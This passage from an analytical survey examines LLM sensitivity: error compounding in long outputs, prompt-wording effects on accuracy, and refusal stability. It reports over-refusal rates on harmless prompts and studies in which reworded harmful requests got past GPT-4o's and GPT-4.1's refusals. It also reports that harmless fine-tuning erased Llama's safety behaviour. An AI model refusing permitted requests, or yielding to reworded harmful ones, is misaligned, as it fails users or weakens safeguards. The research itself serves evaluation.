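which is the earlier recursion with $a = 1-f-r$ and $\delta = f$. With $f = 0.01$ and no recovery, $b_t$ approaches 1, so nearly every long chain fails. If $r = 0.1$, it levels off at $0.01/0.11$, and 91% of chains are on track after 100 steps instead of 37%.

### Picking a token can remove an error or enlarge it

*Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the highest logit. If that logit leads the others by a wide enough margin, the error doesn't change which token is picked, just as rounding 3.02 to the nearest whole number removes the 0.02. But when the top logits are nearly tied, even a tiny error may change the pick, and the next input then differs by a whole token.

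Even when the token stays the same, some of the error remains, because attention at later steps uses the internal states from earlier tokens, and those states still differ slightly.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) observed both effects in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added random vectors of length about 0.0004 to a prompt's embeddings, generated text greedily from each perturbed copy and compared the copies in pairs. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the distance between the internal states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance quickly rose to its maximum.

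Jaca and colleagues interpret this as chaos, which normally means exponential separation, but exponential curves mostly fitted their distances poorly. A simpler description is that the texts stay identical until they reach a near-tie. If one token in 1,000 has a margin smaller than the error, two runs have a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of still being identical after 1,000 tokens. The formula for failures without recovery suits this case well, because two texts that differ in one token can't become identical again, though both may still be correct.

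To find which parts of the transformer are responsible, Jaca and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each part at every layer:

- Attention can stretch a perturbation. Its spectral norm was above 1 at every layer.
- The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, also had a spectral norm above 1 at every layer.
- RMS normalization divides a state by the typical size of its entries, which shrinks a perturbation if the entries are large. It also removes the part of the perturbation that points along the state itself.
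- The residual connection adds a block's input to its output. It therefore carries the whole perturbation forward, including the part that normalization kept out of the block.

When all the parts worked together, a perturbation grew over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The layer measurements gave similar results on a second model, Phi-4-mini.

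Attention is also the only way for a perturbed prompt to affect later tokens, so Jaca and colleagues limited it to a window of recent tokens. The texts diverged almost immediately with very small windows and later with large ones. With some intermediate windows they never diverged, because the first generated tokens were identical and, once they filled the window, the model could no longer attend to the perturbed prompt. These generation results come mainly from one small model. The perturbations were also about as large as the rounding errors of its 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding may have caused some of the divergence.

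### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Some newer methods don't pick a token while the model is reasoning. *Soft Thinking* instead feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, so no step rounds small errors away. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified loop of this kind, in which the input is always a fixed prompt followed by one averaged embedding. For a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of one step is

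$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the network up to its final internal state, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ is a number that divides the logits before the softmax.

The factor $\Sigma_p/T$ measures how close the tokens are to a tie. For two tokens whose embeddings are a distance 1 apart, its spectral norm is $p(1-p)/T$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. At $T = 0.1$, the norm is 2.5 at an exact tie but only about 0.0005 if the logits differ by 1. As $T$ approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding, whose output jumps at ties.

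Jones varied the temperature and a fixed vector added to the internal states, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some settings led to repeating text and others to chaos, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Multiplying the norms of the single-step Jacobians could not distinguish the two. In one set of runs on the smallest model, this gave a typical growth factor of about 20 per step for chaotic loops and 13 for repeating ones, although perturbations in the chaotic loops actually grew by a factor of about 1.35 per step. As with layers, the most stretched directions rarely line up from one step to the next. Jones therefore multiplied the Jacobians over 16 consecutive steps and took the norm of each product. This correctly showed whether perturbations grew in 22 of 24 sampled loops, compared with 13 when using single-step norms.

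A growth factor of 1.35 turns a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ into an error of 1% in about 107 steps. Jones tested this effect by running each loop twice in double precision, changing only the batch layout, which changes the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. This is strong evidence that the amplification factor determines whether rounding matters in such loops, though ordinary generation differs from them because its context keeps growing.

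Jones also tested Qwen2.5-7B's complete answers to 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test changed only the batch size, from 16 prompts to 8.

| Method | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Soft Thinking | 21% |
| Soft Thinking, with identical recorded averages fed back in both runs | 6% |
| Same procedure, feeding back only the most probable token | 17.6% |
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 2.3% |

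The drop from 21% to 6% shows that most of the difference reached the answers through feedback. Feeding back single tokens changed nearly as many answers, so averaging was not the main problem. A more likely reason is that Soft Thinking worked badly with this model. It answered only 22 to 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for greedy decoding.

Results from three better reasoning models support that explanation. Changing the batch layout changed 14.5% to 28.9% of their Soft Thinking answers, but almost all of these changes occurred on problems where the model ran out of its token budget. When the model finished within budget in both runs, the layout changed only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 answers from ordinary sampling. Even if rounding changes the wording of the reasoning, completed reasoning nearly always reaches the same answer.

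### Do long outputs have to go wrong?

The classic analysis of accumulating mistakes comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions affect which situations it faces next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never faced, where the learner has no examples to copy. They proved an upper bound on how much worse the learner can perform than the expert, and this bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

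*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. Suppose that the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and gets everything wrong after the first one. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

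With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this sum is about 4.9 lost steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

As a remedy, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposes training the learner to do well in the situations its own behaviour leads to. This method beat earlier ones on two imitation tasks and a sequence-labelling benchmark. However, the 2020 paper shows that, in the worst case, being able to consult the expert during training gives no advantage over simple copying.

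Yann LeCun has used a similar argument against language models. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he lets $e$ be the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls to one half after 69 tokens if $e$ is 1%. He concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still called these models doomed in September 2025.

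According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. But the argument doesn't really need it. If $e_t$ is the probability of leaving the set at step $t$ when the text is still inside it, the probability of a correct answer is exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

This product approaches zero if $e_t$ stays at 1%, but not if $e_t$ falls quickly enough. With $e_t = 0.01/t^2$, it never drops below 98%. If a model writes a false step, then corrects it and still reaches a correct answer, the text never left the set, so the rate $e$ can be much lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes.

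Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes a similar point and proposes testing it by comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model that allows recovery, like the one with $f$ and $r$ above, on systems that use a program to check the model's output. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that a text can drift from the training data without becoming incoherent or false.

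Another reply is that only a few tokens matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assigns one error rate to $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and another to the rest. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are almost always right, the text is correct with probability of about $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. If every token had a 1% error rate, the probability would be about 0.004%.

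However, this avoids exponential decay only if $k$ grows more slowly than the text's length, which is a hypothesis. One study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite found that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed as the text grows, the decay is still exponential, but slower. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis and did not fit the model to data.

Long correct outputs are consistent with LeCun's formula if $e$ is very small. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how many numbers models could look up in a supplied dictionary and add in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If failures are independent, as the formula assumes, these results imply error rates of about one in 10,000 and one in 2,000 per step. At such low rates, a modest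 improvement in reliability adds hundreds of steps, and compounding errors don't by themselves put a limit on useful length.

### Mistakes already in the context

Both simple models assume that the chance of a new mistake doesn't depend on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a version of the same task that gave a language model one word per turn and asked for the running total. The prompt contained the dictionary and examples, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest language models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs.

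The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carrying over. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

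Larger models still had this problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so context length hardly affected them, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes. The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The absence of the models' earlier reasoning from the context could also have helped.

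Self-conditioning can raise the error rate without causing runaway growth. Suppose the chance of a new mistake is $\delta + cs$, where $s$ is the share of earlier turns that were wrong. If $c$ is below 1, $s$ settles at $\delta/(1-c)$ in the long run. With $\delta = 1\%$ and $c = 0.5$, the error rate doubles to 2% and stays there. The real relation may not be linear. Even a doubled error rate halves the length of task a model can complete if every step must be right.

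The effect also seems to occur outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and observing the results. They estimated that, on three agent benchmarks, 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates rest on the researchers' judgement, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as failing to find another approach.

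Asking a model to check its work doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first, but the checks used up the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the checks. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't need the older ones.

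Models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can fix when the errors come from someone else. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, summarise experiments from 2025 in which Tsui presented the same errors to 14 open models, either as their own or as someone else's. Of the errors that the models could fix when attributed to someone else, they left an average of 64.5% uncorrected when the errors were their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. Since one added word can greatly raise the recovery probability $r$, it isn't a fixed property of a model.

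Petrova and Vejsiu also cite work by Ma and colleagues in which reinforcement learning gave models a usable ability to correct themselves, while training on example answers did not. This fits Ross and colleagues' remedy, because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produced itself, including its mistakes.

### Several agents working together

When a task passes through several agents, one agent's mistake can also become another's input. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the probability of failure when $n$ agents work on separate parts, each fails independently with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the result. The whole then fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $n$ times the failure probability of one agent. With ten agents and $p = 5\%$, the probability is 40%, eight times that of one agent. If a central agent checks the parts and catches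 80% of the errors, the probability falls to about 10%.

The most widely quoted measurements come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. It reports an error amplification of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them alongside its bound as if they were ratios of failure probabilities.

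A 17-fold increase in the failure rate would be impossible on most of these tasks, because a single agent would have to fail less than 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report the ratio of failure rates, which is only between about 1.1 and 1.3. This is an average, and the ratio differs greatly between tasks. The failure rates below are calculated from their reported success rates.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
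|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% |
| Financial analysis | 65% | About 45% | 37% |

On both tasks the coordinated agents failed less often than the independent ones, which is consistent with the idea that checking catches errors. But the type of task mattered more than coordination. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, and dividing the work among agents used up their fixed token budget on messages. Financial analysis has parts that agents can research separately, so even agents that never checked one another's work did better than a single agent.

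## Changes of wording: accuracy and refusal

Users can perturb a language model's input by rewording a request. If the new wording asks for the same thing, the answer shouldn't change, but it often does. A condition number is hard to apply here because there is no agreed distance between two texts.

### Three ways to compare two prompts

*Edit distance* counts the letters or words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Embedding distance* compares vectors that a separate network produces from the texts, usually by the angle between them. A third option is to ask people, or a language model in their place, whether the two texts mean the same thing.

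These measures can give very different results. Adding two letters to the question "Which of these drugs is safe to take with alcohol?" turns "safe" into "unsafe" and changes the right answer. "I'm having wine tonight, so which of these can I take?" shares few words with the original but has the same right answer. Like edit distance, embedding distance can be small between the "safe" and "unsafe" questions, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

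If a condition number uses edit distance to measure changes in the input, a model that correctly changes its answer when "safe" becomes "unsafe" looks extremely sensitive. If it uses judged meaning, the distance between two paraphrases is zero, so any change in the answer makes the ratio infinite.

In practice, researchers set rules for which rewordings count. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless prompts of a kind that models may wrongly refuse. They kept a rewording if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's and the two texts had a character overlap of at most 0.90. The cosine threshold allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between the embeddings, which is not a very small perturbation.

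*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as preserving meaning if it leaves the right answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. A language model and three human annotators found that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information. The paper's criterion fits the earlier question of whether the task is well conditioned, but it applies only to tasks that have a right answer.

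*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) grades rewordings by how much of the original content they keep. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action, level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. These levels rank rewordings by their distance from the original, but calculating a condition number requires a numerical value for each distance.

### A first-order bound inside the model

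Another approach is to measure the distance between two prompts inside the model, where each prompt has become a vector. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, take the hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$ that two prompts produce at some layer, and estimate how much the log probability of a given next token $y$ can differ between them. To first order,

$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \;\lesssim\; \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big\|\;\|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

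This is the rule that the output changes by at most the sensitivity times the change in the input. If the gradient had length 0.02 and the states were 70 apart, the log probability could change by up to 1.4, so the probability itself could change by a factor of up to about 4.

Liu and Chu tested 12 prompt templates that worded the same question differently. Some gave only the question and its options, while others added an opening such as "You are a very helpful AI assistant". They drew 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice datasets and one set of open-ended instructions. They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, all with at most 4 billion parameters.

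In Llama3.2-3B, on the ARC Challenge science questions, the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning rose from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but its product with the distance still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier in which most layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, and that this explains why wording matters so much.

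However, the two measurements aren't comparable. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Their formula for language models uses the raw distance. Hidden states get longer with depth, as in the Qwen model that Li and colleagues measured, so the distance between them grows even if the angle stays the same. If the final states in Llama3.2-3B had length 100, a distance of 70 would correspond to an angle of about 41 degrees. A fair comparison would use relative distance, and the rise to 70 doesn't show that the model moves paraphrases apart.

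The product is a fairer measure, because the gradient shrinks in proportion as the states grow. But the change in log probability is the same whichever layer we use to bound it, so when the bound rises with depth, it is getting looser and the model isn't becoming more sensitive.

The linear estimate is also doubtful over such distances. Liu and Chu drop the higher-order terms because the two prompts are close in meaning, but their own measurements show that prompts with similar meanings can have hidden states that are far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

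They also ran a steering test, in which they replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other prompt's and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without steering, 1.66 when they steered a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The typical gap in probability thus fell from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. Steering reduced the difference in all eleven models.

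Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity, but the result also reveals a gap in the bound. Replacing the whole state would have given the remaining layers identical inputs, and the difference in log probability would have been exactly zero. They must have replaced only part of it, presumably the vector at the last token, while later layers still read the rest of the original prompt through attention. The distance in the formula, and therefore the bound, was then zero, yet the log probability still differed by 0.73 or more. Copying one run's state into another would also bring their outputs closer in almost any network, whether or not its layers increase the distance between paraphrases.

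Within each model series, the average bound correlates positively with an existing measure, PromptSensiScore. For each question, this score is the share of template pairs where one template produces the right answer and the other doesn't. If 9 of 12 templates produce the right answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and the score is 0.41. The correlation rests on only two or three models per series, and Liu and Chu report it only within series, so the bound may not be useful for comparing models from different developers.

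Their most useful result may be a ranking of the kinds of change by how far they moved the hidden state. In most models, typos moved it furthest, followed by changes to spacing, case and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typo is a tiny edit, but it can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Edit distance would rank synonyms above typos, but the results of accuracy tests mostly match the hidden-state ranking.

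Liu and Chu also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in a token's logit than the question did. But a template could have a large influence by this measure without changing any answers, for example by raising every logit equally.

### How much accuracy depends on wording

Research on formatting made this kind of brittleness well known. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by changing only separators, spacing, capitalization and list numbering. With just ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points across models and settings. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

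They also checked whether accuracy varies smoothly from one format to the next. They built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the other tasks. Three random numbers would rise or fall steadily one time in three, whereas independent edits whose effects added up would do so about one time in two. Each accuracy was measured on only 250 examples, so sampling noise may hide some of the order. Still, knowing the effect of one edit seems to give almost no help in predicting the effect of the next, which would make a local slope of little use here.

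The size of the effect also depended on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers. When the output had to begin with the exact expected answer, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead scored the valid option to which the model assigned the highest probability, 11% did.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, scoring the answers both with the usual automatic rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer was right. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points under the usual rule, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, and half a point with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under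 different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the automatic rule recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that scoring each answer option by its most probable paraphrase narrowed the gaps in accuracy between languages, including in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

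Average accuracy can stay stable while many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. That cancellation doesn't help a user who asks only one question. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template, which they take as a sign that templates hardly matter. But the other 27% got a right answer under one wording and a wrong one under another. Even on ARC Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved, the answers to 14% of the questions changed between right and wrong.

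Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. *Padding* means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and *added context* includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
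|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except with GPT-5, while typos and similar noise lowered every model's accuracy by at least 6 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The models had to answer with an option's letter, so some of the drops may be formatting failures of the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering made it more accurate, but reduced its average drop under word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

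These differences are large enough to affect comparisons between models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which the model gets question $i$ right. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{some questions are harder}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{the wording matters}}.$$

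The second part made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This share depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how many questions the wording affects. Suppose that a model always gets 96 of 100 questions right and gets the other four right under half the wordings. The total variance is $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$ and the wording part is $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$, so wording accounts for 51% of the variance but affects only four questions. Another model might always get 80 right and 10 wrong, and get the other ten right under half the wordings. Its wording share is only 20%, though wording affects more than twice as many questions. The share also includes any randomness in the model's sampling, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once.

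Some behaviour holds steady when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts that ask a model what it would deal with first in a difficult situation. Two judges had to approve each rewording, and each model answered it four times. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in its choices.

### Refusal as a decision boundary

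A model's decision to refuse changes abruptly at a boundary, as an image classifier's label does, so slightly rewording a prompt near the boundary can change whether the model refuses.

Some of this switching happens even when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the decision flipped between runs of the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Any study of rewording therefore has to show more change than repeated runs of the same prompt would produce.

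Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started from about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and tried 25 variants of each, for 3,274 runs in total. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o answered at least one variant, in part or in full, for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. The type of content requested mattered much more than the style of rewording. No variant succeeded for one type of content, while GPT-4.1 complied with 24% of the variants for another.

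Heverin describes the variants as preserving meaning, which is doubtful for several of them. Some asked for more or less detail, some added safety limits, and some asked for a general description instead of specifics. A model that refuses detailed instructions but gives a harmless overview may be making the right decision both times. Heverin also used requests that the model had already refused, so random variation could only show up as a failure to refuse. Repeating the original wording 25 times would have shown how much of the effect came from chance.

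The opposite mistake is to refuse a harmless request. For each harmless prompt that a model refused, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They scored how much the model's token embeddings, token probabilities and overall uncertainty differed between the refused and accepted prompts, and called a refusal severely confused if the average score reached 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average confusion score | Severely confused refusals |
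|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their rates of severe confusion differ by a factor of a hundred. Most of that difference comes from the threshold of 0.75, which is just above Mistral's average score and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. The averages differ by only a tenth, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04.

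The score also moves in the wrong direction for a measure of sensitivity. It rises when the model represents the two prompts more differently, whereas a condition number is largest when the decision changes even though the inputs are almost the same. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model accepts some versions and refuses others.

The effect of wording on refusal can also vary between models under the same test. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) took 200 sensitive requests, added a sentence saying that they came from a lawyer, and then reworded that sentence. A Llama model refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, but refusals rose from 34 to 57 for a model called Apertus.

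### Refusals of text in pictures

Models that accept pictures can read instructions written inside them, which adds ways to change a request without rewording it. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) gave 18 such models pictures of written instructions and asked only for a description of the image. They tested 1,200 harmful instructions and 1,200 harmless counterparts, each in its original form and with five changes: a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, smaller type and translation into another language.

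For the harmful instructions, the refusal and direct-answer rates of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version shifted by more than 25 percentage points across the changes, while the average shift for the GPT-5 and Gemini families was below 5 points. A noisy background alone raised GPT-4.1's refusals from 70% to 82%. Translation often had a stronger effect than the visual changes. Translation into Chinese cut GPT-5-Nano's direct answers from 86% to 62%.

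Ren and colleagues conclude that models which refuse more are less robust, but GPT-4.1, which refuses about 70% of the pictures, has many more borderline cases than GPT-5, which refuses 3%. If a change of wording shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same small amount in both models, the refusal rate moves in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original rate. This is 0.21 for GPT-4.1 and 0.027 for GPT-5, so we would expect GPT-4.1's rate to move nearly eight times as far even if the two models were equally sensitive. Changes in opposite directions also cancel in these rates, as they do in accuracy.

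Ren and colleagues argue that the best response to a harmful picture is to describe its harmless parts and warn about the rest. GPT-5-Nano did this most often, but for only 12.9% of the harmful pictures.

### What a neighbourhood of prompts adds

A single prompt shows which side of the boundary it is on, but testing many variants of it also gives some idea of how far away the boundary is, much like a classifier's margin. This requires no access to the model's logits.

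In Heverin's data, GPT-4o answered 4.4% of the variants at least in part, but 28% of the requests (18 of 65) had at least one success in 25 tries. Those 18 averaged about four successes each. If every request had the same 4.4% chance per variant, about 67% of them would have had at least one success. Most of the requests therefore seem to be well inside the refusal region, with a minority close to its edge. The overall refusal rate of 95.6% would be the same if the risk were spread evenly over every request.

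Heverin summarises each neighbourhood by its entropy, which is zero if all 25 variants get the same kind of response and rises as the responses become more mixed. For example, 21 refusals and four full answers give an entropy of 0.63 bits. The median entropy was zero for both models. Heverin also reports a pooled entropy for each model, but it depends only on the overall rates of refusal and compliance, so it contains no information about particular requests.

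The result of a neighbourhood test still depends on which variants the researcher chooses. Those variants take the place of the norm in a condition number, so two researchers with different ideas of a harmless rewording will measure different sensitivities. The test is also closer to adding random noise to an image than to attacking it, because an attacker would search for a wording that works instead of choosing one at random. Even if a model refuses all 25 randomly chosen variants, the true failure rate among such variants could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

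## Safety behaviour under changes to weights and training data

People often change a language model's weights after its safety training, for example by *quantising* the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or *fine-tuning* it (training it further on a smaller data set). If we treat the weights as the input and the refusals as the output, we can ask whether a small change to the weights causes a large change in refusals. The weights depend on the training data, so we can ask the same question about small changes to the data.

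### Curvature in place of slope

For a picture or a prompt, sensitivity starts with the slope. Near a trained optimum, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is close to zero, since otherwise another step would lower the loss. The curvature then decides how much a small weight change $\Delta$ matters:

$$\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal L(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\Delta.$$

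Here $\theta$ contains the weights and $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step of length 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. The same step in a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

As with images, a random change to the weights usually has far less effect than a chosen one. If a model has a million weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.0000005 on average. Fine-tuning steps aren't random, so they may follow the steep direction.

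To study refusal, we need to know how changing the weights affects the model's answers as well as its training loss. *Fisher curvature* measures the effect on the answers. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log probability of an answer that the model might give. The Fisher matrix $F$ is the average of $gg^{\mathsf T}$ over prompts and answers. Its curvature in a given direction is the average squared rate at which the log probabilities change along that direction, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. For a small weight change $\Delta$, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\Delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's answers before and after the change.

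Curvature is measured against absolute changes in the weights, so it depends on how the network is written. For example, if the weights of the network $f(x) = abx$ change from $a = b = 1$ to $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, the output stays the same for every $x$, but the curvature of the squared error with respect to $b$ grows 10,000-fold. A 1% change in $b$ still has the same effect as before. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately raise the curvature without changing the outputs, by enlarging some singular values of a weight matrix and adding a layer that cancels the effect. High curvature alone therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is fragile.

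### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless instructions, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. They also tested versions with extra refusal training. The table compares unsafe answers with scores on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. *LoRA* freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them.

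| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama with about 10,000 extra refusal examples, all weights | 0%, 59.6%, 67.6% | 63.1%, 47.2%, 27.6% |
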